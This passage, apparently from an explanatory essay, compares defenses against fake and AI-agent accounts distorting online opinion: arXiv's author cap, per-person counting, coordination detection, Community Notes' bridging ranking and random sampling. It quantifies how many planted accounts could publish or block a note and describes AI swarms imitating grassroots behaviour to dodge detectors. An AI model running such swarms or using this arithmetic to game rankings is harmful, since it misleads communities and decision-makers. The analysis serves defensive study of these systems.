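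On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each person to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. She explains that the effort of writing papers used to limit how many one person could submit, and that this may no longer hold because of AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators.

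In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, but the total can still rise under a cap on each person. If arXiv enforced the rule without exceptions, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month.

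Research groups can also get around the limit easily, because it applies only to the author who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Five colleagues who take turns can submit ten papers a month. Proof of personhood would not prevent this, because nobody needs a fake identity to do it.

The cap also restricts people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have, when researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can legitimately produce results faster. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit. A cap on comments would have a similar drawback. A resident who has read every document about the bus lane and corrects mistakes in forty discussions may be the forum's most useful member, but would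 be among the first to reach the limit.

An analyst who only wants to know what people think can avoid silencing that resident by letting people write as much as they like but counting each person once. arXiv could not do this because its problem was the work of checking papers, and a forum whose moderators are overwhelmed has the same problem.

Some analysts may think nine comments should count for more than one because they suggest stronger feelings. They could weight each person by the square root of their comment count. The bus-lane opponent's nine comments would then count as three against the supporter's one, making opposition 75 percent. But if the opponent posted them from nine accounts, they would count as nine again. Any rule that gives a person's later comments less weight than the first rewards people for pretending to be several people.

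### Looking for coordination

Sites that can't verify people can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. A typical program records which links each account shared, which posts it liked and when it was active. It gives rare actions more weight than common ones, compares every pair of accounts, and picks out the groups whose members behave most alike.

It is hard to decide how much similarity to expect between accounts with different owners. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts in a day and two accounts each like 20 of them. If they choose at random, they will have 0.4 likes in common on average, and ten would be almost impossible. But if both owners read only the 40 posts about a bus lane and each likes half of them at random, they will have ten in common on average. Genuine campaigners' likes can overlap even more, because they send each other lists of posts to support.

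Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and can be hard to tell apart from an AI swarm. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate it. Their proposals include public audits of detection systems, prompt disclosure when a company flags an account, and a way to correct mistaken flags. They argue that voluntary action by platforms may not be enough, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring them revenue.

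Classifiers that detect coordinated campaigns can be much less accurate on unfamiliar activity. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier on the daily coordination patterns of legitimate Twitter communities and of campaigns that predate today's AI agents. Its score, from 0 to 1, combined how much campaign activity it caught with what share of its alarms were correct. It scored 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had already seen, but 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because it raised more false alarms.

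Equal weighting also makes this kind of detection harder. When an analyst counts comments, the 15 fake accounts write about 100 each and leave a long record to compare, but when the analyst counts accounts, each of the 83 has to write only one. Two accounts with one comment each can't share ten likes, so investigators have to rely on registration dates, network addresses and other technical traces.

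### Ranking by agreement across groups

Another approach is to reward agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a feature of X, uses it to decide which notes appear under misleading posts. Users write the notes, and other users rate whether they are helpful. In the basic version, the program predicts each rating as

*µ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *µ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems across viewpoints. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The program estimates these values from past ratings and publishes notes with a high *i*ₙ, so a note gains little from support that a shared viewpoint can explain.

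Suppose 90 people from one camp and ten from another rate two notes. In the large camp, 90 percent approve of the first note, but only 10 percent of the small camp do. The second note has 70 percent approval in each camp. By a simple count, the first note wins, 82 percent to 70. Giving each camp equal weight, which is roughly what the formula does, lowers the first note's approval to 50 percent and leaves the second's at 70.

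As with Polis, the software used for Anthropic's public constitution, this makes planted support less effective and planted opposition more effective. For example, a rule might require approval from at least 60 percent of each of two camps of 100 people.

| Operator's aim | Real approval in the two camps | Fake accounts needed, simple count | Fake accounts needed, both camps must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
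| Get a divisive note published | 90% and 10% | 50 | 125 |
| Block a note that both camps like | 80% and 80% | 67 | 34 |

To publish the divisive note, the operator needs all 125 accounts to pass as members of the hostile camp, where they would outnumber the real members. The program assigns accounts to camps by their past ratings, so each account needs a suitable rating history, which AI agents can build up gradually. X also requires each contributor to have a unique phone number, which makes each account more expensive.

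*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) found the same weakness in simulations, where 5 to 20 percent of raters, working together, could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. The algorithm also withheld many good notes when nobody attacked it. The simulations don't show that anyone has coordinated to suppress notes on X.

AI can both rate and write notes. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues used one language model to combine existing notes into new ones and a second to select the versions most likely to win support from both sides. People compared these with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the AI version 75.2 percent of the time. This could be an improvement, since 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never had one published. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI writes notes and people still rate them.

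More notes also mean fewer ratings for each one, unless volunteers do more work. If volunteers supply 10,000 ratings a day, 200 notes get 50 ratings each, while 400 notes get only 25. By the simple formula, raising a note from 50 to 60 percent then takes 7 planted ratings instead of 13. A model that is good at finding words both camps like could also write misleading notes that rank well, because the ranking measures agreement, not accuracy.

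For the same reason, agreement-based ranking can't replace a measure of public opinion. If a town is evenly split on the bus lane, the system will favor a statement that both sides accept, such as a call for better signs. That may help the discussion, but the council still won't know how many residents want the lane.

### Asking a random sample

The methods described so far cover only people who chose to take part. Even if every account belonged to a verified person with one vote, a count of those who posted would still miss 189 of the 520 Reddit members. With a random sample, the researcher chooses whom to ask.

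How well random sampling limits the effect of fake accounts depends on the list the researcher samples from. If an operator adds 130 fake accounts to the 520 real members, a random sample of 100 accounts will include about 20 fakes and reproduce the false 60 percent. A list of home addresses is much harder to fill with invented people. An operator who couldn't predict which addresses would be sampled would have to control the answers of about a fifth of all households on the list to move the survey result from 50 to 60 percent.

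Randomly selected people can still decline to answer, and with response rates below one in ten, the sample is partly self-selected. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone, which doesn't include any bias from people declining. Such surveys are too expensive to run for every online dispute, so they make the most sense for decisions that justify the expense.

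Online surveys still need identity checks. A letter with a login code shows that the invitation reached a particular address, but not whether a resident or an AI agent typed the answers. In-person interviews would remove most of that doubt, but they cost more.

A forum could combine proof of personhood with random sampling by polling 200 randomly chosen verified members, including those who never post. If they all replied, the result would have a margin of error of about seven points and would describe the forum's verified members, though not the wider public. The table compares this and the other defenses.

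| Defense | What it stops | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each account once | A few prolific accounts dominating the total | Operators with many accounts; silent readers | Analysts, who need to know which account wrote what |
| Proof of personhood | Cheap creation of many accounts | Rented or stolen credentials; agents that post for verified people; corrupt issuers | Users, above all those without documents or with reason to fear surveillance |
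| Contribution caps | Heavy posting by one account | Contributions spread over several accounts or colleagues | Committed participants |
| Coordination detection | Accounts with the same content, timing or targets | Accounts that act only once or vary their behavior | Platforms; genuine campaigners flagged by mistake |
| Agreement-based ranking | Support from only one camp | Fake members of both camps; organized blocking | Volunteer raters; readers who never see useful notes |
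| Random sample from a list of addresses | Volunteers and invented people | People who decline; answers from an AI agent | Whoever pays for the survey |
| Random sample of verified members | Domination by frequent posters; most fake accounts | People outside the forum; rented credentials | The forum and the members it asks |
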